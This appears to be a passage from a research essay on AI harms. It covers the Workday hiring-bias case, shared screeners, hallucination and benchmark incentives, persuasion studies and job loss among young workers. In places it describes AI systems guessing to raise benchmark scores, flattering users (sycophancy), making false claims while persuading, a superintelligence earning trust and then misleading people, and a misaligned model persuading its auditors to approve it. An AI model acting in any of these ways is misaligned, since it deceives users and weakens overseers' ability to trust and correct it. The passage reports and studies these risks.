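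Mobley's age claim rests on disparate impact, a legal theory that doesn't require proof of intent. He must show that a specific practice significantly disadvantages a protected group. In *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join this claim. She reasoned that Workday's recommendation system could count as a single policy affecting all of them, even if employers gave its recommendations different weight. At that stage, the plaintiffs only had to plausibly allege such a policy.

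In June 2026 Lin also let the plaintiffs pursue a claim that the software can screen out people with disabilities through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in their employment history, according to CNA's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools*. Workday replied that its technology looks only at job qualifications. An audit that changes only the name on a résumé can't settle this dispute, because both versions contain the same gap.

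*Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* (Hoff, 2026) reported that the plaintiffs asked in September for permission to sue on behalf of all affected applicants. According to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, from the law firm Duane Morris, they claim that rejection rates differ from the expected rates by more than 18 standard deviations for Black applicants and more than 15 for women. Such figures practically rule out chance, but they are a poor measure of the size of a disparity because they grow with the number of applications. A one-point difference in rejection rates, such as 50% versus 51%, would reach 18 standard deviations with about 1.6 million applicants in each group, while a ten-point difference would reach it with about 16,000.

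On 10 November Workday asked Lin to refuse this request and to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. It argued that its customers make the hiring decisions and that most of them never used the skill-matching feature, as Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* reported. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which describes the two filings, reports that Workday also cited the plaintiffs' declarations. According to Workday, these describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. If applicants do equally badly without the software, it adds nothing to the harm, but establishing that would require comparing the success rates of similar applicants at both kinds of employer, not just listing failed applications.

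The court had not ruled by 12 November, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026), and the hearing is set for 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

### When many employers share one model

The dispute over whether the plaintiffs can sue together is partly about how similar the software's results are across employers. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many institutions relying on the same system. Suppose ten employers each reject half of their applicants. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten reject a given applicant is 0.5¹⁰, about 0.1%. If they all follow one screener that gives the same result for that person each time, the chance is 50%. Each employer rejects as many people as before, but half of the applicants are now rejected by all ten.

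A more accurate screener can therefore shut out more people. Suppose each of the ten employers used to reject 20% of qualified applicants by mistake, independently of the others. A qualified person who applied to all ten would be wrongly rejected twice on average, but only about one such person in ten million would be rejected by all ten. If the employers switch to a shared screener that wrongly rejects 5%, the average falls to half a rejection, but one qualified person in twenty is rejected by all ten. The new system is better for the employers and most applicants, but much worse for those it misjudges.

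Sharing a screener can also widen the gap between groups in the share of applicants rejected by every employer. If ten employers each reject 50% of White and 52% of Black applicants independently, all ten will reject about 0.098% of the White applicants and 0.145% of the Black ones, a gap of about 0.05 percentage points. If they share a screener, all ten will reject 50% and 52%, a gap of two points.

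Real employers fall between these extremes. Workday says that two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that customers configure them separately. Human managers' decisions aren't independent either, because many managers share the same prejudices and some applicants are unqualified for every job they try. But even partial agreement produces the effect. If all ten employers give the same answer to a fifth of applicants, and reject half of that group, about 10% of applicants will be rejected by all ten, even if the employers decide independently about everyone else.

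Employers may not avoid the problem by buying from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of several hundred models, using general knowledge tests and a résumé-screening task. If two models both err on a multiple-choice question with three wrong answers, they would choose the same one a third of the time by guessing at random. The models agreed much more often than chance would produce. Models from the same company tended to make similar mistakes, and so did the larger and more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

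*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with a measure that corrects for how accurate the models are. One possible reason is that developers train their models on much of the same text. Another is that strong models fail mainly on the hardest questions, where one wrong answer may be especially plausible or the answer key may be wrong. If the second reason explains most of the agreement, the models may differ more in hiring than they do on tests. Either way, an employer can't assume a second model will catch the first one's mistakes.

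### Whether stronger models value people unequally

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) make a broader claim in *Utility Engineering*. They argue that as language models become more capable, their choices increasingly fit a single scale of values, and that on this scale some people count for more than others. The researchers gave models many pairs of outcomes and asked which one they preferred. They then assigned each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², so that the probability of choosing x over y is

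P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x and y have the same average utility, the probability is 50%, and it approaches 100% as x pulls ahead. A model whose choices went in circles, with A over B, B over C and C over A, would fit the formula badly. The more capable models had fewer such circles and fitted it better.

Researchers can calculate exchange rates from the fitted utilities. If a model is indifferent between saving ten people in one country and one person in another, it values a life in the second country ten times as much. In the researchers' analysis, GPT-4o valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States, a ranking that probably nobody at OpenAI intended.

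Critics doubt that such answers reveal stable values. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examined surveys of models' cultural values and found that small changes in how a question was presented could change the result considerably. The four newer models that Roy and colleagues tested were also sensitive to order. Each chose the stronger of two résumés significantly more often if it came second, and two of them chose it less than half the time if it came first. A forced choice may also create a preference where none exists, because a model that has to pick one of two groups of people can't answer that they matter equally.

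Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders, so a habit of choosing the second option should cancel out. Random answers also wouldn't produce a consistent ranking across many comparisons. The results are good evidence of a pattern in how models answer one kind of question, but different wording might produce a different pattern, and neither would necessarily match what a model does when it helps run a hospital or distribute aid. Researchers could check whether the same exchange rates appear when agents divide a budget among patients from several countries.

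### Bias in far stronger systems

A far stronger system could probably infer an applicant's race, age or health from details that people overlook, so removing names from applications would protect people less than it does now. Whether it used those inferences would depend on its goal. Even a system that predicted job performance from good records would use them where they improved the prediction, which might be unfair. If Mazeika and colleagues are right, a stronger system might also rank people in a consistent order that its developers never chose. This would be a form of misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend.

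The changes since GPT-3.5-turbo suggest that developers can reduce a bias quickly once they know how to measure it. To find out how much of the reduction comes from greater capability, researchers would have to compare several sizes of the same model, before and after post-training, and test for bias related to dialect and career gaps as well as names.

Even a very accurate system would make some mistakes, and its accuracy would give every employer a reason to use it. An applicant it misjudged could ask for a second opinion, but that would help only if the person or system giving it didn't make the same mistake.

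## False information and persuasion

AI can lead people to believe false things in several ways. A language model may state a falsehood by mistake, as when it invents a court ruling. A propagandist may use a model to write lies and run the fake accounts that spread them. A model may also argue so well in conversation that people change their minds, whether or not its claims are true. More capable models should make fewer mistakes, but they could also be more useful to propagandists and more persuasive.

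### Why language models guess

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

The researchers trace such errors to both stages of training. In the first stage, when a model learns to predict text, it can learn spelling from patterns. Birthdays follow no pattern, so it can get one right only by having seen it or by luck. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage, because a text that mentions many birthdays only once has probably left out many others. The model has still learned what a statement about a birthday looks like, so it produces plausible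 dates for people whose birthdays are missing too.

A more general result links writing true statements to recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are plausible errors. Any language model can take this test if one counts a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues proved that

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − V/E − δ

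where V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of plausible errors, and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated. For birthdays V/E is about 1/364, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and δ tends to be small after the first stage. A model that misjudges 10% of the test statements will therefore make errors in nearly 20% of what it writes, or more. This holds even if the training text contains no errors at all.

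Post-training could teach the model to answer "I don't know". But developers compare their models on benchmarks, which are standard tests, and most of these give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined worked this way. Suppose a model can reliably answer 60 questions out of 100 and has a 30% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. Its expected score is 72 if it guesses, compared with 60 if it answers "I don't know" to the other 40. A developer who goes by the score will prefer the model that guesses, although about 28 of its answers will be false.

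The researchers propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If an answer has a probability p of being correct, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This expected score is above zero, the score for "I don't know", only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, the penalty is three points (the paper gives it as two, which doesn't match its formula). An answer with an 80% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it is worth giving. A guess with a 30% chance has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8. In the example above, the guessing model's total falls from 72 to −12, while the model that answers "I don't know" instead of guessing stays at 60.

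Kalai and colleagues want these penalties in the main benchmarks. Separate tests for hallucination already exist, but a model that does well on them still scores lower on all the others. Three of the four researchers behind the proposal work at OpenAI, so they know what developers reward, though their explanation also spreads the blame across the whole field. Their argument is theoretical, and they didn't train a model under the new grading to see how much less it would hallucinate.

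More capable models avoid some of these errors. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", but a later DeepSeek model that reasons step by step spelled the word out and counted correctly. A model with a search engine can look up a birthday. But some facts aren't on any website, and some problems, such as breaking strong encryption, may be too hard for any computer. Even a superintelligence would sometimes have to choose between guessing and admitting that it doesn't know, and its choice would depend on what its training rewarded.

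Human approval can also reward falsehood, because raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. A model trained on their ratings may learn to flatter, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) worry that a chatbot and a vulnerable user could reinforce each other's delusions. They simulated 300 conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia and another played the chatbot, and found that paranoia in either one increased paranoia in the other. No humans took part, so the simulation shows only how a chatbot might adapt to such a user. Two of the researchers, who work in British mental health clinics, report similar patterns in patients with emerging psychosis and mania. Making a model more capable does not fix sycophancy, because a better model can predict more accurately what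 a user would like to hear.

### How well assistants report the news

The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to measure how often AI assistants give bad answers about current events. For the resulting report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them.

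The EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) reported significant problems in 45% of the answers from four AI assistants, but many of these answers weren't false. Sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31% of all answers, for example because a link didn't support the claim next to it. Significant inaccuracies affected 20%, and 14% lacked important context. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three assistants. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented jokes from a satirical programme as evidence.

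Apart from sourcing, the AI assistants did worst on fast-changing stories. Journalists found significant problems in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

The BBC had run a similar test a few months earlier. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in the first test to 37% in the second. The assistants' refusals to answer also fell, from 3% in the first round to 0.5% of all questions in the second. The drop in refusals is consistent with developers rewarding guessing, but it could have other causes.

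The raters worked for organisations that compete with the assistants for an audience. They also told the assistants to use their own broadcaster's material where possible, which may have caused some of the sourcing errors. A high error rate doesn't by itself show that assistants leave people worse informed than they would be without them. Luettgau and colleagues (2026) found that talking to an assistant increased people's political knowledge as much as searching the web did.

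The models in the EBU test are now well over a year old, and the broadcasters said they hoped to repeat the test regularly. In a BBC survey, just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately, and people who trust it that much are unlikely to catch its errors.

### Cheap lies and coordinated accounts

AI could make it profitable to deceive more people by reducing the cost of labour. *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (Carlini, 2025) gives the example of phishing, in which a fraudster poses as a bank or a colleague to get money or passwords. A message tailored to the victim works much better than a mass mailing, but researching one person can take hours or days, so fraudsters tailor messages only for valuable targets. Suppose the research costs $200 per person and one person in fifty hands over $3,000. The average return is $60, so the fraudster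 loses an average of $140 per attempt. If a model does the research for $2 and its messages work only as well as a human's, the fraudster makes an average of $58 per attempt and can profitably target almost anyone.

Political propaganda also gets cheaper to produce, but it still needs an audience. During the 2016 American election campaign, the Internet Research Agency, a state-backed Russian organisation, paid people to run fake Twitter accounts. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) recount in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that just 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content, and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They don't consider the operation a complete failure, because the agency also wanted to sow distrust.

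Political actors have since begun to use AI. In 2024 up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*. Donald Trump circulated a fake image of Taylor Swift endorsing him, which she publicly corrected. Such fakes also make it easier to dismiss real evidence. The Atlantic Council (2024) described a viral claim that photos of the crowd at a Kamala Harris rally were fake, although thousands of people had been there. Researchers call this the "liar's dividend", since a politician can answer a genuine recording of misconduct by claiming that AI made it.

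Some propaganda seems to be written for language models. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network publishes the same articles on hundreds of websites that are awkward to use and have few human visitors. Schroeder and colleagues infer that the network mainly targets the software that collects training data for language models. If a model learns from these articles, it may repeat their claims to people who would never visit the sites. Greater capability could help here, because a model that weighed the reliability of its sources would be less likely to repeat false claims.

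Schroeder and colleagues worry most about what they call malicious AI swarms. A swarm is a group of agents with lasting identities and memories that pursue a common goal, adapt to people's reactions in real time, work across several platforms and need little human supervision. Older networks of fake accounts tend to post the same text at the same times, and platforms catch them by looking for these patterns. The agents in a swarm could each have their own style, interests and daily rhythm. They could join a local gardening group, talk about gardening for months and bring up an election only when it mattered. They could also test thousands of versions of a message and spread the ones that worked.

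A swarm of AI-run accounts could make a fringe opinion look popular. Suppose you have no idea whether a rumour is true, and each person you ask is right 60% of the time. If ten people independently tell you it is true, the odds in its favour are (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. If all ten accounts belong to one person who is also right 60% of the time, the odds are only 1.5 to 1. Readers who mistake that one person for ten will be far too confident in the rumour.

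So far this is mostly a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues describe the political harms as conditional, and expect them mainly where platforms profit from engagement without checking who is behind it. They propose that platforms continuously monitor for unnatural coordination and submit to public audits. Nobody would then have to rule on what is true, but operators could train their agents to imitate real grassroots movements, and a detector strict enough to catch them might silence real movements too. The researchers therefore aim to make swarms more expensive and risky to run, and don't expect to stop them all.

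### What makes a model persuasive

Distributing a message widely does little if nobody believes it. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied how much models can change political opinions and why some are more persuasive than others. They had 19 models talk to 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured a model's effect as the difference in final ratings between the people it had tried to persuade and a control group. An effect of ten points means that average agreement was ten points higher, for example 55 instead of 45, not that 10% of people switched sides.

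GPT-4o shifted opinions 41% more in a conversation than with a 200-word message. The researchers then compared several ways to increase the effect.

| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
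| Instruction to argue with facts and evidence, instead of just "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Information about the individual participant | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, so different post-training probably explains the gap between them. That gap was larger than the 3.2-point gain predicted from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Picking the best draft raised the effect of a model small enough to run on a laptop from about six points to nine, which made it at least as persuasive as the August version of GPT-4o. A company that restricts its largest model therefore can't prevent others from building a persuasive one. Picking the best draft added much less to models that had already had extensive post-training.

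Personal information about the listener made little difference to how persuasive the AI was, though many people fear being manipulated this way. Psychological techniques such as appealing to the listener's moral values did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Providing information worked better. Models and instructions that produced more checkable claims per conversation tended to change more minds, and each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

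Many of those claims were wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. They found that 81% of the claims were accurate. But when the March version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. This version was also about 13 points less accurate than the August one. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would shift opinions by 15.9 points. Nearly 30% of the claims made with that combination were inaccurate.

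The falsehoods don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it produced slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, false claims were not associated with extra persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. A model pushed to produce many supporting facts seems to run out of true ones and add false ones. If so, a more knowledgeable model could be just as persuasive with fewer errors. Among models with identical post-training, the larger ones were more accurate, but GPT-4.5, one of the largest in the study, made more false claims than the much older GPT-3.5.

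### AI against expert persuaders

These experiments didn't compare AI with people who are skilled at persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against several groups of people. These included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions, and the best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Participants in the conversations weren't told whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

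| Persuader | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. They narrowed the gap slightly, but the improvement could be due to chance. Of the participants who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people.

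Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI replied almost instantly with 294 words. When the researchers then made the AI write about as slowly and briefly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The AI therefore seems to have won more by quantity than by any deep understanding of the people it talked to. But the restriction changed the length and speed of its messages as well as the number of claims, so the experiment can't prove that the claims themselves made the difference.

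Participants were bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation with whether participants felt the persuader had made things up (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). The accuracy of persuasive AI therefore depends largely on whoever builds and instructs it. Other experiments have used AI conversations both to talk people out of conspiracy theories and to persuade people to believe them.

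A final experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a company that had raised over £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with a conversation about something unrelated, talking to a canvasser increased donations by 6.6 pence per participant, and talking to the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

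In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. Among those who answered, the effect of a single conversation with AI on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The earlier study had found that about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In the donation experiment, participants received another £1 about four and a half months after the conversation, and neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on what they gave.

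### Why elections have changed so little

Even if fifteen minutes with a chatbot can move opinions by thirteen points, AI played only a minor role in the 2024 elections, according to *Don't Panic (Yet)*, an essay by the communication researchers Felix Simon and Sacha Altay (2025). The essay concludes that politicians' own willingness to lie mattered far more. Some had predicted a "tech-enabled Armageddon" before the elections, but Simon and Altay had argued against such fears in 2023 with the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier.

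*Don't Panic (Yet)* argues that producing misinformation was never the main obstacle to influencing people with it. The supply was already large, and a false article has no effect unless people come across it, pay attention and trust the source. People mostly seek out content that fits what they already believe, so much misinformation reaches those who need no persuading. Voters also bring long-standing loyalties, interests and experiences to an election. The paper cites Kalla and Broockman (2017), who analyzed 40 field experiments and found that their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. In another experiment, 1.7 million persuadable voters were shown an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with only tiny effects on turnout.

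Simon and Altay also dispute that people are gullible. An analysis of studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries found that people are good at recognising false news and that, when they make mistakes, they tend to doubt true news. This can be true even though participants couldn't spot an AI's false claims. An invented statistic about hospital waiting times, in a conversation full of correct ones, is much harder to notice than a made-up headline, which is often obviously implausible.

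The evidence from elections mostly supports the sceptics. Tech Policy Press noted that Britain's Alan Turing Institute found no significant evidence that AI changed results in 2024. But in *Countdown to the Midterms*, Linzer and Harper (2025) warn against mistaking the lack of a catastrophe that year for stability. Nobody can rerun an election without AI, so a small effect could easily have gone unnoticed. The data on how campaigns use AI are also poor. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* describes an effort to collect AI-generated material directly from American campaigns, including those for lower offices, where some researchers expect AI to matter more because these races get less media coverage.

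The election results are compatible with the laboratory results because the two measure different things. In the experiments, researchers paid people to have a long conversation with a chatbot and asked for their opinion right afterwards, mostly on policies about which many had no firm view. In an election, a campaign must first get people to talk to its chatbot, and the effect must last until polling day and outweigh party loyalty. Suppose a campaign persuades 5% of voters to have such a conversation, and 2% of those switch candidates because of it on election day. That is one voter in a thousand, which changes the margin between two candidates by 0.2 percentage points, enough to decide only a very close race.

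### What a stronger persuader could change

The results so far give little reason to expect superhuman persuasion from size alone. At 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in computing power, adding ten points to a model's effect would take about two million times as much. Today's models also have an advantage because of how much information they supply, and reading speed limits how much people can take in. But better post-training has already produced larger gains than size, and a far more capable system might find the one argument that matters to a particular person. The weak effect of personal information in the experiments doesn't rule this out. The models knew only a participant's opinion, the reasons for it and a few facts such as age and party, which is much less than an assistant would know about someone who had used it every day for years.

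The limit on attention may weaken first, even without smarter AI, because assistants already have the audience that a propagandist would have to find. *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) notes that millions of people now use chatbots to look up information about elections. If the developer of a popular assistant made it favour one side, or someone else tampered with it to do so, it could influence people repeatedly in conversations they had started themselves. Repetition might make up for how quickly each conversation's effect fades, though nobody has yet tested this with AI over many months. Two campaigns using equally persuasive AI might cancel each other out, but if one company supplied both, it could still decide which positions its model would argue for.

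The need to earn people's trust limits persuasion less than it appears to. Simon and Altay point out that people accept surprising claims from scientists and journalists who have proved competent and reliable. A superintelligence that gave correct answers for years would earn the same kind of trust, and with better reason. It could then mislead people on the few questions they couldn't check. Other AI systems might expose the deception if they didn't share its errors or goals.

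Some limits on persuasion would probably remain even with more intelligent systems. Voters would still have limited time to listen, and it is hard to talk people out of what they see for themselves, such as a closed factory or a higher rent. People also stop following even their own party when it goes too far against their interests. Platforms can require proof of identity, which would keep many artificial persuaders from reaching their targets. A sufficiently capable system might get around some of these obstacles, but the persuasion experiments provide no evidence about that.

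All these limits concern changing many people's minds for a long time, but some harms require only a brief effect or a few people. In the donation experiment, the AI's effect didn't last, but the charity kept the money. Similarly, a fraud victim only has to believe a story until the transfer goes through. A persuader could also target the few people whose decisions matter most, such as an election official or a bank's head of payments. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the people who audit AI systems, whom a misaligned model might try to persuade to approve it.

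## Job loss from AI so far

In the donation experiment, an AI raised about three times as much per conversation as professional canvassers. A charity might respond by dismissing its canvassers, or it might keep them, add the AI and hire more staff to spend the extra money. AI can displace workers even while total employment rises.

### How automation can cut or create jobs

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed a widely used model of this process in papers such as *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). They treat a job as a bundle of tasks. Automation displaces people from some of these tasks, but it also raises productivity. If the product gets cheaper and customers buy more of it, the firm needs more people for the tasks that remain. New tasks may also appear, such as checking the machine's output. The total amount of human work is

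human hours = number of orders × human hours per order

Automation lowers the hours per order and may raise the number of orders, so the total can go either way.

Suppose a translation agency has 100 employees, who each work 150 hours a month and together translate 1,500 documents. Each document takes ten hours: six to draft, three to check and one to deal with the customer. Labor costs $40 an hour, so the agency charges $400 per document to cover its costs. An AI then takes over the drafting for $20 per document. Four hours of human work remain, so the agency can lower its price to $180.

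| Situation | Documents a month | Human hours per document | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,500 | 10 | 100 |
| With AI, orders rise by half | 2,250 | 4 | 60 |
| With AI, orders triple | 4,500 | 4 | 120 |
| With AI, orders rise by half, one new task | 2,250 | 5 | 75 |

In the last row, customers also want each text adapted to local readers, which takes a person an hour. Without that new task, the agency keeps all 100 jobs only if orders grow to 2.5 times their original number. Customers would have to be quite sensitive to price, ordering about 1.15% more for each 1% cut in price.

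The effect on jobs extends beyond the agency's payroll. If the 3,000 extra documents in the third row came from rivals who still spend ten hours on each, the rivals would lose 200 jobs while the agency gained 20. But customers who save $220 on a document may spend the money elsewhere and create jobs there. The kind of work also changes, so if beginners used to do most of the drafting, the agency may hire fewer of them even when it grows.

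### How many firms use AI

In the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, only 3.7% of firms reported using AI in September 2023, according to Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment*. The share was about 18% in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026. The last two figures can be fairly compared because they come from the same question.

In this survey, a firm where one person drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that has automated its call centre. Use is more common among American workers, close to half of whom use AI according to surveys cited by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*. Neither figure measures how much work AI has taken over. In October 2026 Yale's Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs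 Remain Unclear* (2026).

### Young workers in payroll records

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. They tracked the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million employees in the sample each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how easily language models could automate their tasks. Software developers and customer service representatives are in the most exposed group.

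Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed group. The researchers therefore titled their summary *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers Has Widened to 19%* (2026). The gap concerns people aged 22 to 25. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young people who had worked in exposed occupations, there were now 89. If employment there had kept pace with that of people the same age in less exposed occupations, there would have been 110:

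gap = 1 − 89/110 ≈ 19%

The 19% figure compares two groups whose employment both changed, so it doesn't mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. Suppose exposed and less exposed occupations each employ 100 young people, and ten people who would have become programmers become home health aides instead. Employment is then 90 and 110, a gap of 18%, although everyone has a job. Such moves may explain part of the real gap, since total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only about 2%. But employment grew in every older age group, by as much as 11%.

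The gap was 15% in July 2025. An October 2026 update of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* showed that young workers' losses in AI-exposed occupations were deepening, with weak signs of the same pattern among workers up to age 34. Base pay has changed much less than employment, though the payroll data leave out bonuses and shares.

One reason to suspect that AI contributed to the losses is that they depend on how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on conversations with Claude to separate uses that replace a person's work from uses that assist it. Young people's employment fell in the occupations with the most replacement. Where AI mainly assisted people, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. Young people may be more affected because new graduates have mostly codified knowledge, the kind people learn from textbooks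 and written procedures. The researchers suggest that language models are good at this kind of knowledge and worse at what people learn on the job.

Education is another reason for doubt. The table shows the percentage-point difference in employment growth between the most exposed fifth of occupations and the least exposed fifth. The last column adjusts for the share of college graduates in each occupation.

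| Age | Unadjusted | Adjusted for education |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 | −9.1 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | −4.5 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | −1.5 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | 0.0 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −2.9 |

Only the differences for the youngest group are statistically significant, and the adjusted difference is significant only by a lenient standard. Whether the adjusted or unadjusted figure is closer to AI's effect depends on why occupations with many graduates did badly. If AI replaces what colleges teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. If the pandemic left graduates less well prepared, the unadjusted figure includes harm that AI didn't cause.

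The pandemic also distorted the starting point, because occupations exposed to AI did unusually well in 2020. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations has fallen about 30 points from its 2020 peak, relative to the least exposed fifth. About 13 of those points only reversed the boom, which was over by late 2022. The other 17 took relative employment below its pre-pandemic level.

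Finally, the 19% gap is a poor estimate for the American economy as a whole because the payroll sample contains too many large firms and exposed occupations. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, employment of the youngest workers in the most exposed occupations fell 2.2 points behind the least exposed between 2022 and 2024. That difference could be due to chance, and the comparable figure in the payroll data was 13.2 points. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services but differ on education, health and public administration.

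### Remote work as a rival explanation

Many jobs exposed to AI can also be done from home. Beginners who work from home may learn less from colleagues, which gives firms a reason to prefer experienced workers. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that blaming AI is premature without accounting for remote work. Their data cover 243 million new hires and 407 million online job advertisements from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025.

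Lambert and Schindler first estimated the effects of AI and remote work separately. By 2025, a large increase in exposure to AI (two standard deviations) predicted a fall of around five percentage points in the junior share of new hires, and the same increase in exposure to remote work predicted a fall of about the same size. When they estimated both effects together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

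The timing also favours their explanation. In all four countries, the junior share of new hires was already about five points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out (David Deming, *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, forklightning). In a separate study, the economist Joshua Mask found that new workers in remote-friendly occupations earn less than those in other occupations, and that exposure to AI has no consistent negative effect (Temple University, *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young*, 2026).

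Brynjolfsson and colleagues got a different result when they applied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could to the payroll data. Exposure to AI still predicted a decline in the junior share of hires after they accounted for remote work. In their own analysis, accounting for remote work reduced the difference for the youngest workers only from 17.9 points to 15.2. The results may differ because Lambert and Schindler used job advertisements and professional profiles on social media instead of payroll data. They also identified junior workers by role, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues used age.

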